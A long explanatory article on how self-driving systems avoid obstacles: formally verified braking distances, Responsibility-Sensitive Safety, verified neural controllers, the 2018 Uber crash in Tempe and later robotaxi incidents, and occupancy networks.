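The theorems depend on bounds for the robot's brakes, reaction time and measurements, and for the obstacle's speed. These bounds are symbols, so an engineer can insert the figures for any vehicle. Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions that allow for imperfect equipment. If the robot may be wrong about its position by up to a certain distance, it adds that distance to the gap. If its speedometer may be wrong, it calculates with the highest speed it could be going. If its brakes may be weak, it calculates with the weakest braking they could provide. Each version is valid only if the error stays within the stated limit.

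The table shows what happens when the example car keeps exactly the required distance but one of the assumptions used to calculate it is wrong. The distance is 43 metres from a still obstacle in every row except the last, where it is 51 metres from a moving one. The results follow from the equations above.

| What is actually true | Distance the car needed | Car's speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors find the obstacle only at 30 m | 43 m | 12.6 m/s |
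| The obstacle is 2 m closer than the car calculates | 45 m | 4.9 m/s |
| The car is travelling at 21 m/s, not 20 | 47 m | 6.9 m/s |
| The software takes 1 s to react, not 0.5 s | 53 m | 11.0 m/s |
| The brakes give 3 m/s², not 6 | 77 m | 14.1 m/s |
| The obstacle approaches at 5 m/s, not 2 | 63 m | 7.8 m/s |

Small errors in distance have large effects because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. If an obstacle is 2 metres closer than expected, the car hits it at nearly 18 km/h.

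The theorem holds for any kind of obstacle, but somebody has to choose *V*, the bound on obstacle speed, and that choice can depend on what the obstacle is. If the car recognises a sofa, *V* can be zero and 43 metres is enough. If an unfamiliar object might be an animal that can run at 10 metres a second, the car needs 82 metres. Mitsch and colleagues allow for this with a theorem about any number of obstacles, each with its own top speed, so that a system with suitable sensors can treat different kinds differently. In their model, the car can be safe without recognising obstacles, but it has to drive more slowly.

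A real vehicle can check some of the assumptions as it drives. KeYmaera X can derive a runtime monitor from the verified model, a small program that compares sensor readings and control decisions with what the model allows. If the controller commands acceleration when the gap is too short, or an obstacle moves faster than *V*, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as braking. This works best against bad decisions by the software, because braking is still safe when the monitor detects them. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the monitor may detect this only when the car is already too close.

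### The car must be able to stop within what it can see

The theorems so far treat the positions of obstacles as known. A further one covers a robot with a limited field of view. The robot must keep a safe distance from every obstacle in sight, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path. Mitsch and colleagues describe the field of view as an angle, so their condition limits speed on bends. On a straight road the limit is the distance at which the sensors detect an obstacle, and the same reasoning applies. If that distance is *D*, the highest safe speed for still obstacles is the *s* that solves

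*sε* + *s*²/2*b* = *D*.

With the example car's brakes and reaction time, a range of 60 metres allows a top speed of 24 metres a second (86 km/h), and a range of 30 metres allows 16 (58 km/h). These limits depend only on range, braking strength and reaction time, so better reasoning about solid bodies cannot raise them.

The theorem does not rule out every collision with an obstacle the robot has not seen. If an obstacle comes from outside the field of view and hits the robot, the model treats the obstacle as responsible. That is reasonable for a cyclist who shoots out of a side street. But in practice, an object is "visible" only if the sensors detect it. If they miss a crate in plain view, the crate counts as invisible, and the robot can drive into it without contradicting the theorem. *D* therefore has to be the range at which the sensors reliably detect the obstacle that is hardest to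 detect among those the car might meet, such as a thin chain rather than a truck. A runtime monitor does not help, because it uses the same sensor readings.

The model is also two-dimensional, so for an overhang like the jet's tail at Felts Field, other software would have to mark the ground beneath it as an obstacle before the formula could apply.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted a transparent mathematical definition of safe driving that every self-driving car could be required to meet. RSS assigns duties according to role. The car behind has to keep its distance from the car in front, and at a junction the car without priority has to give way. RSS doesn't require a car to allow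 for the worst possible behaviour of everyone nearby, because that would make driving in traffic almost impossible.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains that a single car cannot ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour, so RSS promises only that a self-driving car will never cause an accident. If every car followed the RSS rules, there would be no accidents. Passive safety makes a similar concession, but it assigns responsibility for a collision according to whether the robot was moving, while RSS relies on conventions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls these conventions social because they combine an obligation to avoid aggressive driving with permission to drive assertively, and what counts as aggressive depends on the society.

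The roles greatly shorten the gap a car must keep when following another. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second and the one in front can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, so it needs at least 25 metres to stop. RSS lets the car behind subtract this from its own stopping distance, which leaves a gap of about 18 metres. (RSS normally also allows for acceleration during the reaction time, which this example sets to zero.) Passive safety requires a gap of 120 metres, because it treats the car in front as an obstacle with a top speed of 20 metres a second that might turn round at any moment.

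No motorway could run with gaps of 120 metres at that speed, so RSS is far more practical there. But it also assumes that the car in front won't stop instantly. If that car hits a stalled lorry and stops dead, the follower 18 metres behind brakes as planned but still hits it at about 17 metres a second. A passively safe robot would have had room to stop, because Mitsch and colleagues allow for obstacles that halt or change direction instantly.

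RSS also requires more from perception, because the system has to identify the object in front as a vehicle and determine its lane and who has priority. These traffic roles don't apply to a sofa, and a system that mistakes the sofa for a moving car will leave too small a gap. Engineers could combine the two approaches by using roles where the system recognises them and the category-free distance for everything else.

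*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS in the same logical framework. It proves in KeYmaera X that cars following the RSS rules do not collide along the direction of travel, then translates the verified model into Python code for testing in a simulator.

### Neural controllers and verification since 2025

These proofs can also constrain a learned controller. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a car with another car ahead or behind in a single lane. They proved that a set of permitted accelerations prevents collisions for a trip of any length, even if reaction time and braking power vary within bounds. They applied the result to a small neural network that had learned by trial and error in a highway simulator when to brake, coast or accelerate.

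When the front car braked hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although braking could have prevented a crash from every starting state. Prebet and colleagues attribute this largely to the training simulator, where the cars ahead rarely made emergency stops. They then tried two safeguards that use the proved condition. A runtime monitor replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and a shield picks the network's highest-rated action among those the proof permits. With either safeguard, the network did not crash in any of the 1,000 runs.

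More varied training also helped. The team trained a second network in a simulator where, at every decision, each surrounding car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop. Without a safeguard, this network completed 1,000 runs with hard-braking cars and never crashed. However, a verification program that searched the network's possible inputs found 11,059 regions where its choice broke the proved condition. When the team simulated an example from each region, 4,852 led to crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 did with a hard-braking car ahead. A learned controller can therefore pass 1,000 tests and still have thousands of regions where its choices can cause a crash, though these counts are not crash rates, because the program searched specifically for failures.

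The simulator caused some of the problems. In its default setting, the "brake" command only lowered the target speed by one increment. If a car was doing 10 metres a second with a target of 20, the command lowered the target to 15, so the car sped up. In 181 of the ordinary-traffic cases and 40 of the hard-braking ones, the car crashed even though it made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. These crashes happened because the simulator calculated motion in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps. Both faults are mismatches between a model and what it is supposed to describe, and the proof has the same weakness when engineers apply it to a real car.

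*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the approach to part of Autoware, an open-source driving system. It models a vehicle that follows waypoints and combines a KeYmaera X proof with runtime monitoring of the actual controller. The controller follows a path that other software has planned, so the proof does not cover perception.

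## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a body detected but misclassified

The proofs of safe braking take the obstacle's position as given. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car's sensors in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car still hit her at 63 km/h. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was killed while pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

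The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before impact. The board also faulted Uber's safety culture, Arizona's oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing at that spot while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as Ryan et al. (2024) recount in *What's my role?*, and the company settled with Herzberg's family.

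An attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, but would probably still have stopped in time. The software detected her even earlier.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.

| Seconds to impact | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
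| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
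| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer works; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel, which switches the system off |

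The car did slow slightly towards the end, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The system reported no sensor faults. Radar and lidar detected Herzberg in the dark long before the forward camera's recording showed her, which was about two seconds before impact. She wasn't an unfamiliar object in the usual sense, since people and bicycles are both common in driving data, though a person walking beside a bicycle is less so. The system never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road.

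### How each new label erased her motion

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the system used an object's label to predict its path. Each category had a goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. The system generated possible paths from the goal and the object's tracking history, which listed the places where the system had previously detected the object.

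When the system changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated it as if it had just appeared. The system then had only one position, so it couldn't calculate speed or direction. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting Herzberg for a second, but the system changed her label from "other" to "vehicle" and predicted that she would stay where she was.

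Even when a label lasted long enough for new history to build up, the goal assigned to that category skewed the prediction. At 3.9 seconds, the "vehicle" label had lasted for 0.3 seconds, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive along the left lane, which Herzberg was walking across. A system that kept all her earlier positions but gave the goal as much weight might have made the same mistake.

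The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. So it had a version of the solidity rule for things it could not identify, and 1.5 seconds before impact it applied that rule by planning a path around an unknown object partly in its lane. But it planned to pass on the right, and Herzberg was walking from left to right. Within 0.3 seconds she had moved far enough to block the new path too.

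A correct label would have helped only somewhat, because the system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Its designers had not allowed for jaywalking, although Uber's operators told investigators they regularly met jaywalkers. The system could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, as long as it kept labelling her a pedestrian.

The system's main failure was to treat one body on a connected path as a series of new bodies. Infants seem to expect objects to be continuous and solid, and this failure concerned continuity more than solidity.

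### The one-second delay

At 1.2 seconds the system finally predicted a collision. It then deliberately did nothing for a second.

Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

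After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it had detected the hazard too late for that, it would sound an alert and slow gently, because the designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Police tests showed that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had come on instantly. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond, the car would have reached the point of impact at about 31 km/h instead of 63. Uber's own limits ruled out braking this hard, since deceleration that builds up at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained.

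### One persistent body without a label

Suppose the system had treated all these detections as one body, ignored the labels, and assumed the body would keep moving as it had been.

The NTSB places Herzberg about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and at the edge of the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. The lane widths put that edge about 6 metres from the kerb, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres a second. At a steady pace, she would enter the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact and end up slightly to the right of its centre. Both fit the evidence. The system first placed her partly in the car's path at 1.5 seconds, and the damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side.

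The lidar first detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact. One second later, she had moved about 1.8 metres sideways. If each position could be wrong by 30 centimetres, her estimated speed could be wrong by 0.6 metres a second, giving a range of 1.2 to 2.4 metres a second. At any speed in that range, she would enter the car's lane before the car arrived, though at the top of the range she would have just got across by then. The system could therefore have had good reason to slow down with about four seconds left.

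The car also had room to stop. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it was about 80 metres from the point of impact. If the software had taken half a second to react and then braked at 3.5 metres per second squared, half of Uber's limit, the car would have stopped in about 74 metres. At the full limit it would have needed about 52 metres, so it could have waited until roughly 2.8 seconds before impact. The situation would then never have met Uber's definition of an emergency, and the one-second delay would not have begun.

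A label-free system that assumed the pedestrian was standing still would have done much worse. It would have reacted only when part of her body was in the lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, with less than 30 metres left. Under Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 40 metres to stop, even if the software reacted instantly.

These figures rely on hindsight and on positions that the investigators had already cleaned up. Real lidar readings at 80 metres are sparse, and the apparent centre of a person with a bicycle can shift as different parts reflect the laser. But the first usable estimate comes 1.4 seconds before the last chance to stop, which leaves time to compensate for considerably worse data.

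The Tempe crash also fits poorly with the diagnosis in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which traces the faults behind fatal collisions to the task of detecting whether an obstacle exists. The paper analyses an older lidar algorithm without neural networks and establishes strict bounds on what it can detect. *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses such an algorithm in a safety layer separate from the main driving system. Although that layer could have detected Herzberg more steadily, Uber's system already had evidence that something was there but lacked a usable estimate of where she was going.

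### Uber's claim about its revised software

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed most of the features that had failed. The system now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it would only make a collision less severe.

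Uber told investigators that it had run a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. It said this version would have detected Herzberg and correctly classified her as a pedestrian at a distance of 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software would also have predicted her path across the road and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. The NTSB reports this as Uber's account and does not describe an independent test.

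The timing is plausible, since it is close to the estimate above. But Uber's result does not show that tracking without labels would have been enough, because the revised software also recognised her. Uber had changed several things at once, and the software's predictions still used both her category and her earlier positions.

Better recognition might have prevented the crash without a new tracking method. The Volvo came with an automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had set it to switch off when Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 cases it avoided the collision, because slowing the car gave her time to walk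 clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h.

### Following a body without naming it

Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which stores an estimated position and speed for each object, predicts where the object will be next, and corrects the estimate with the new measurement. An association step decides which new detection belongs to which existing object. Neither the filter nor the association step requires the object's category. *Data collection from highways* (2026) notes that in modern trackers the association step works the same way wherever the detections come from. Its own tracker detects objects by picking out patches of the image that differ from the background, so it needs no training data.

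Labels still improve tracking. The filter needs a figure for how far an object may depart from steady motion, and this differs between a bus and a pedestrian, who can turn round in one step. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, gave each category its own figures, and their tracker confused objects substantially less often. They also found standard filters severely overconfident, so a planner that relies on one may leave too little room. The Tempe crash shows that a new label should change these figures without deleting the object.

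Learned systems can also follow bodies without a fixed list of categories. *NOVA* (2026) replaces hand-written matching rules for each category with a network that judges whether a detection continues an object's earlier trajectory. It reports that most matching errors involve nearby objects with similar shapes and movements. Herzberg was alone on the road, so following her was easier than following one person in a crowd. *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains networks to predict motion in lidar point clouds without object categories. It uses the division between the ground and everything above it as a clue to what can move, and one version needs no human annotation.

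Broken tracks remain a practical problem. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) gives a timeline in which the taxi dropped its track of her two seconds before hitting her, then detected and classified her only intermittently. Braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, but the taxi sped up slightly. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) measures how often a perception system splits one object's track into several, because its scenario-extraction software treats the pieces as separate objects.

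A system can also use an unstable label as a warning. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) describes a program that flags an object when its label changes or when it disappears without moving out of the frame. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that Uber's car should have slowed down while its sensors disagreed. This would probably have been safe because no other cars were on the road, but it might cause problems in heavy traffic.

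### Where the body will go next

Herzberg's solidity did not imply that she would keep walking. A person moving at 1.8 metres a second can stop within about a metre, so she could have stopped short of the car's lane until roughly two seconds before impact. Under Uber's limits, the car had to decide by 2.8 seconds before impact. No system could have been certain at that point that she would step in front of the car, so any system would have had to act on the probability that she would.

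The worst-case rule of Mitsch and colleagues does not require such a forecast. It would have made the car respond to Herzberg very early, but also slow for almost anyone standing within 7 metres of its path. A person moving at 2 metres a second covers roughly that distance in the 3.4 seconds the Volvo needed to react and stop. A car can use observed motion to tell a person walking into the road from one waiting at the kerb, and knowing that the body is a person helps it judge how quickly that motion might change.

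Knowledge of a category can also mislead. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi in Phoenix came up behind a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes the tow truck driving straight along a central turning lane while the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane on its right, where the taxi hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

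In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo says the collisions happened because the two vehicles pointed in different directions, which led its software to mispredict the pickup's motion. The company updated its cars by mid-January and in February filed a recall covering 444 vehicles. It has not described the path its software predicted. The software probably expected the pickup to move roughly where its wheels pointed, or to swing into line behind the truck, as vehicles normally do.

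If so, the Tempe remedy would have worked here too. The pickup was at an odd angle but had been moving steadily along the road, so a tracker that ignored its shape and extended its recent motion would have predicted that it would continue along the road. But that tracker would do worse with an ordinary pickup starting to turn, because the vehicle's angle is an early sign of where it will go. Neither past motion nor category predicts movement reliably in every case, and knowing that an object is solid does not settle which to use.

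Solidity limits how long a planner should trust a forecast that keeps failing. If the Waymo car was gaining on the pickup at 2 metres a second, with half a second to react and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed a gap of only about 1.3 metres to match the pickup's speed before touching it. A final check against the pickup's measured position and speed could have prevented both collisions, even with the wrong prediction of its path. At Tempe, where the car was travelling at 70 km/h and Herzberg was walking across its path, a check that late could not have stopped the car in time.

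## Occupancy networks: learning to detect filled space

An occupancy grid divides the space around a car into small cells and records the probability that each one is filled. It attaches evidence to places, whereas the software in the Tempe car attached evidence to objects and discarded it each time an object's label changed. A planner can apply the solidity rule by checking whether the car's path crosses cells that are probably filled.

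In *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe this approach as putting geometry first, because the system works out which space is filled before identifying what fills it. They argue that driving depends heavily on where things are and much less on their exact categories. They list overturned vehicles, two-section trailers, gravel and rubbish among the obstacles that are difficult for category-based systems.

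### How the evidence adds up

Robotics engineers used occupancy grids long before they had neural networks to fill them in, and the classic version needs no training.

Take one cell on the road ahead. Suppose that before any measurement it is as likely to be filled as empty, so the odds are 1 to 1. The lidar then records an echo from it. Spray or a stray reflection could also cause an echo, but suppose that an echo is four times likelier if the cell is filled than if it is empty. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

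new odds = old odds × (chance of this reading if filled ÷ chance of this reading if empty)

One echo raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%, and a third to 64 to 1, or 98.5% (64/65).

A laser pulse that passes through the cell and reflects off something further away is evidence that the cell is empty. If that reading is four times as likely for an empty cell as for a filled one, it divides the odds that the cell is filled by four, bringing them back to 16 to 1. Cells behind a reflecting surface keep their starting odds because the pulse provides no evidence about them. This includes the inside of a crate, but that doesn't affect planning because the car would have to hit the crate's surface before reaching the inside.

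Even odds are too high for an open road. If only 1% of its cells are filled, the odds start at 1 to 99, so three echoes raise the probability to 39%, and it takes five to pass 90%. A system that starts from 1% will have fewer false alarms but react later. The calculation also treats the readings as independent. If a single cloud of spray causes all three echoes, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the probability in the first example should be 80% rather than 98.5%.

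### From camera images to a grid

An occupancy network is a neural network that produces the grid, often from camera images alone. Sima, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Scene as Occupancy*, published a detailed example called OccNet. It works in four steps:

1. A network converts the image from each camera into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the edges, textures and shapes in each small patch.
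2. The program transfers these features to a flat map of the surroundings, 200 cells long and 200 wide. It also brings in the map from the previous moment.
3. Four further stages add height, dividing the map into 2, 4, 8 and finally 16 layers. At each stage, the program calculates where a cell would appear in the camera images and draws on the features at that spot.
4. For every cell, the network outputs either "empty" or one of 16 categories. It also estimates a velocity for each filled cell.

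The finished grid covers 100 metres by 100 metres and is 8 metres high. It has 640,000 half-metre cells, and halving their width would raise the number to over 5 million. Shi and colleagues count the computing load among the main drawbacks of grids. Range is another limit, because this grid ends 50 metres ahead of the car. A car that relied on it alone could safely drive at up to about 78 km/h, according to the stopping formula of Mitsch and colleagues with the same brakes and reaction time as before.

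The layers help with overhangs like the jet's tail at Felts Field, because cells can be empty at ground level and filled above. But with half-metre layers, a tail at 1.2 metres and a garage beam at 2 metres are only one or two cells apart in height.

A grid can also follow an object's outline. A detector's box around a construction vehicle either leaves out the crane arm or includes a lot of empty air. To compare the two methods, Sima and colleagues converted boxes into grid cells and scored both on trucks, trailers and construction vehicles. They used intersection over union, which is the number of cells filled in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number filled in either. The grid scored 18.1% and the boxes 15.9%. With finer, quarter-metre cells, both scores fell but the gap widened, with the grid at 13.4% and the boxes at 9.9%.

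These numbers are low. Over all filled cells, including the road surface, the best version of OccNet reached 41.1%. At that score, a network that marks as many cells as are actually filled gets about 58% of them right. The measure is harsh because a wall marked half a metre too far away counts as both a row of missed cells and a row of false ones.

The grid still improved planning. The team used recorded drives to plan three-second paths from different descriptions of the scene. With OccNet's grid, 1.35% of the paths led to a collision, compared with 1.59% for boxes from the same network. Even perfect boxes gave 1.50%, so much of the benefit probably came from the grid's more accurate shapes. The comparison included only vehicles and pedestrians, so it did not test planning around unfamiliar objects.

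### Training labels that need no names

To train such a network, engineers need correctly labeled grids, and nobody can fill in 640,000 cells by hand for every image. Lidar automates most of this work. The engineers drive a car with both cameras and lidar, then mark a cell as filled if it contains echoes and as empty if pulses passed through it. The network receives only the camera images and produces its own grid, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to bring that grid closer to the lidar grid. After training, the network can run on a car without lidar.

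A single lidar sweep leaves most cells without a reading, so Sima and colleagues combined sweeps from many moments. To keep moving objects from smearing, they used existing 3D boxes to separate each object's points from the background and combined those points separately. The result was 34,149 labelled frames from 850 driving scenes, with more than 1.4 billion cells. Huang (2023), in *Tri Perspective View for Vision Based 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, instead trained a network on sparse lidar labels alone, and it still produced a prediction for every cell. Most camera-based methods still depend on lidar data or labelled cells for training, according to Marcuzzi, Nunes and colleagues (2025), in *SfmOcc*.

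Detector training discourages the network from drawing a box around an object that has no category, such as a mattress. Occupancy training instead penalises the network for marking the mattress's cells as empty, because laser pulses bounce off it regardless of category. Every odd object on the road during recording therefore becomes another example of filled space.

The network also learns the errors in its labels. Glass lets laser pulses through, so cells filled by a glass panel can be labelled empty. If an object without a bounding box moves during the recording, the software treats it as background and smears it along its path in the labels.

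### From columns to volumes

*Real-time category-based and general obstacle detection for autonomous driving* (2017) describes a simpler system that Garnett, Silberstein and colleagues built at General Motors. The system divides the camera image into narrow columns and finds the row in each column where the nearest obstacle meets the ground. On a flat road, that row gives the obstacle's distance. The network can also classify a column as clear, or as containing an obstacle so close that its base is out of view.

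A program generated the labels from lidar data. It removed the ground points, grouped the rest into clusters, and traced the lower edge of each cluster in the image. It ignored clusters less than 20 centimetres high, so the network was not trained to report a brick or a low plank. The program labelled a column clear only if no point was higher than 5 centimetres and some echoes came from beyond 18 metres. Without the second condition, it could have labelled a column clear when a dark object there had absorbed the laser.

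Running this network alongside an ordinary detector added about 20% to the processing time. However, the network performed worse on images from a different type of camera than the one it was trained on. On images from a roof-mounted camera, a network trained on similar images scored 0.855 out of 1, while one trained on images from a low fisheye camera scored 0.685. Training on both sets closed the gap. A system that outputs only one row for each image column also cannot represent clear road under an overhang.

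Tesla made the three-dimensional version widely known. Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* explained that the company's Autopilot team had first tried labelling each pixel as drivable or not, but a few pixels near the horizon had a huge influence on the shape of the drivable space. Estimating a distance for each pixel worked close to the car, but further away, straight walls came out wavy. The team's occupancy network combines the images from eight cameras into one grid with an occupancy probability for each cell, and it runs in 10 milliseconds.

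Tesla originally intended the grid only for stationary things such as walls and trees, because a separate network handled vehicles and pedestrians. Then a test car encountered a pickup truck that looked like a fence. While the truck was moving, the vehicle network classified it as a truck. After the truck had waited at a traffic light for several minutes, the network no longer classified it as a moving object. Tesla responded by putting everything into the same grid, so that an object could not be left out of both categories. As at Tempe, the problem arose because the system changed its label for the same object.

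With moving objects in the grid, the network also had to estimate how the filled cells move. Otherwise the car would brake for a vehicle ahead as if it were a wall, even though that vehicle will be gone by the time the car arrives. (Other networks predict future video, which is a related task.)

Teslarati (2022) quotes Elluswamy's claim that Autopilot was already using these predictions and that the system prevented about 40 crashes a day in which drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. The figure is the company's own, and it is weak evidence about how the system handles unfamiliar objects, because drivers who press the wrong pedal are likely to be heading for shopfronts, garage doors and parked cars.

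### Shapes missing from the training data

An occupancy network can detect an object without classifying it, but it still learns to do so from training data. If nothing in that data resembled a grand piano, the network may mark the piano's cells as empty, and the planner will treat the lane as open. This is the main objection to relying on such networks for safety.

Supporters can reply that a piano has a lot in common with the objects in the training data. It touches the road, hides the tarmac behind it, and its parts shift together in the image as the car approaches. A network that has learned to use these cues should mark the cells the piano occupies as filled. Experiments are needed to show whether networks learn the cues well enough.

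*UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea in flat images, without building a three-dimensional grid. For each box it proposes, the detector estimates what share of the area contains objects of any kind, and it keeps boxes with a high enough share even if no category fits. The team trained it on eight road categories from Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes, and on everyday images from LVIS, in which objects outside those categories served as examples of "unknown".

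The table gives the share of unfamiliar objects that the detector found in its top 100 predictions per image. A prediction counted if its box overlapped the true box by at least half. The standard score in the third column comes from the usual method of judging whether a box contains an object.

| Test | Unfamiliar objects | Standard score | Occupancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Bins, bags, wheelchairs, animals, trailers | 13.2% | 15.7% |
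| BDD100K | Traffic signs and lights | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Mostly small items such as lost cargo | 48.6% | 58.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Conspicuous obstacles | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | Conspicuous objects, often large | 93.8% | 93.8% |

The occupancy score made a clear difference only for lost cargo. Results varied much more between tests, and this variation seems to depend more on how visible the objects were than on how unfamiliar they were. Schmarje and colleagues explain that the objects in Cityscapes are often small and partly hidden in the background. The test is also fairly easy, because many of the "unknown" objects probably resembled something in the training images from LVIS, which covers over a thousand everyday categories.

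Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector, did better still when it searched for a long list of objects that a language model had suggested might turn up on a road. It found 30.5% of the unfamiliar objects in Cityscapes and 74.0% of those in Lost and Found. These results suggest that dropping categories is not always the best way to find objects outside the usual list. However, Grounding DINO is too slow for real-time driving, whereas UNCOVER processes 26 images a second.

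Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) ran a test with real three-dimensional grids in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*. They used an image generator to add 26 kinds of object, including animals, furniture and bin bags, to street scenes from two versions of the KITTI dataset, then estimated where each object would be in three dimensions. Their system, OccOoD, predicts the grid from camera images and gives each cell an anomaly score, which should be high where the network's output differs from its usual output for a known category.

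OccOoD's AUROC was 65.9% on the first dataset and 67.3% on the second. AUROC is the chance that a random cell from an inserted object gets a higher anomaly score than a random cell from elsewhere, so guessing would give 50%. A second measure is higher when a system flags the inserted objects and little else, and it allows small errors of position. With a tolerance of 1.2 metres, OccOoD scored 38.7% and 29.2%, compared with 35.1% and 23.5% for the network it builds on. With a tolerance of 0.8 metres, its score on the first dataset roughly halved to 19.6%, so many of the flagged cells must have been about a metre out.

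Both measures test whether the system flags an object as strange. A car could stop for an inserted cow that the network had labelled a vehicle, as long as the network predicted that the cow's cells were filled. Predicting that those cells are empty is a more serious failure, and OccOoD cannot flag it because it gives the lowest anomaly score to every cell it predicts to be empty. When Zhang and colleagues removed this rule, the AUROC on the first dataset rose from 65.9% to 75.6%. This suggests that the network had predicted, with some uncertainty, that a fair number of the objects' cells were empty. Removing the rule also cut the second score by more than half, since the system now flagged many cells that really were empty.

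The inserted objects were never physically on the road, and their "true" positions were estimated from depth in an artificial image, so some of the errors may come from the test itself. Neither UNCOVER nor OccOoD measures how often the system marks enough of an unfamiliar object as filled in time for the car to stop, which is what matters most for the solidity rule.

### Measured distance and inferred distance

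How much the objection matters depends on where the distances come from. Lidar times a pulse in the same way whether it bounces off a piano or a car. An occupancy grid built from these measurements without training can still miss objects that are small, dark or far away, but being unfamiliar does not make an object harder for it to detect. The older lidar algorithm that Bansal and colleagues analysed has the same advantage.

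Two cameras side by side can also measure distance. If they are a distance *B* apart and have a focal length of *f* pixels, a point at distance *Z* appears shifted between the two images by

*d* = *fB*/*Z* pixels.

With the cameras 30 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a crate 40 metres away shifts by 7.5 pixels between the two images. If the software misjudges the shift by half a pixel, it will place the crate at about 37.5 or 43 metres. At 80 metres, the same error gives a distance of about 71 or 92 metres. The software must also find the same point in both images, which is difficult on a blank wall or in the dark.

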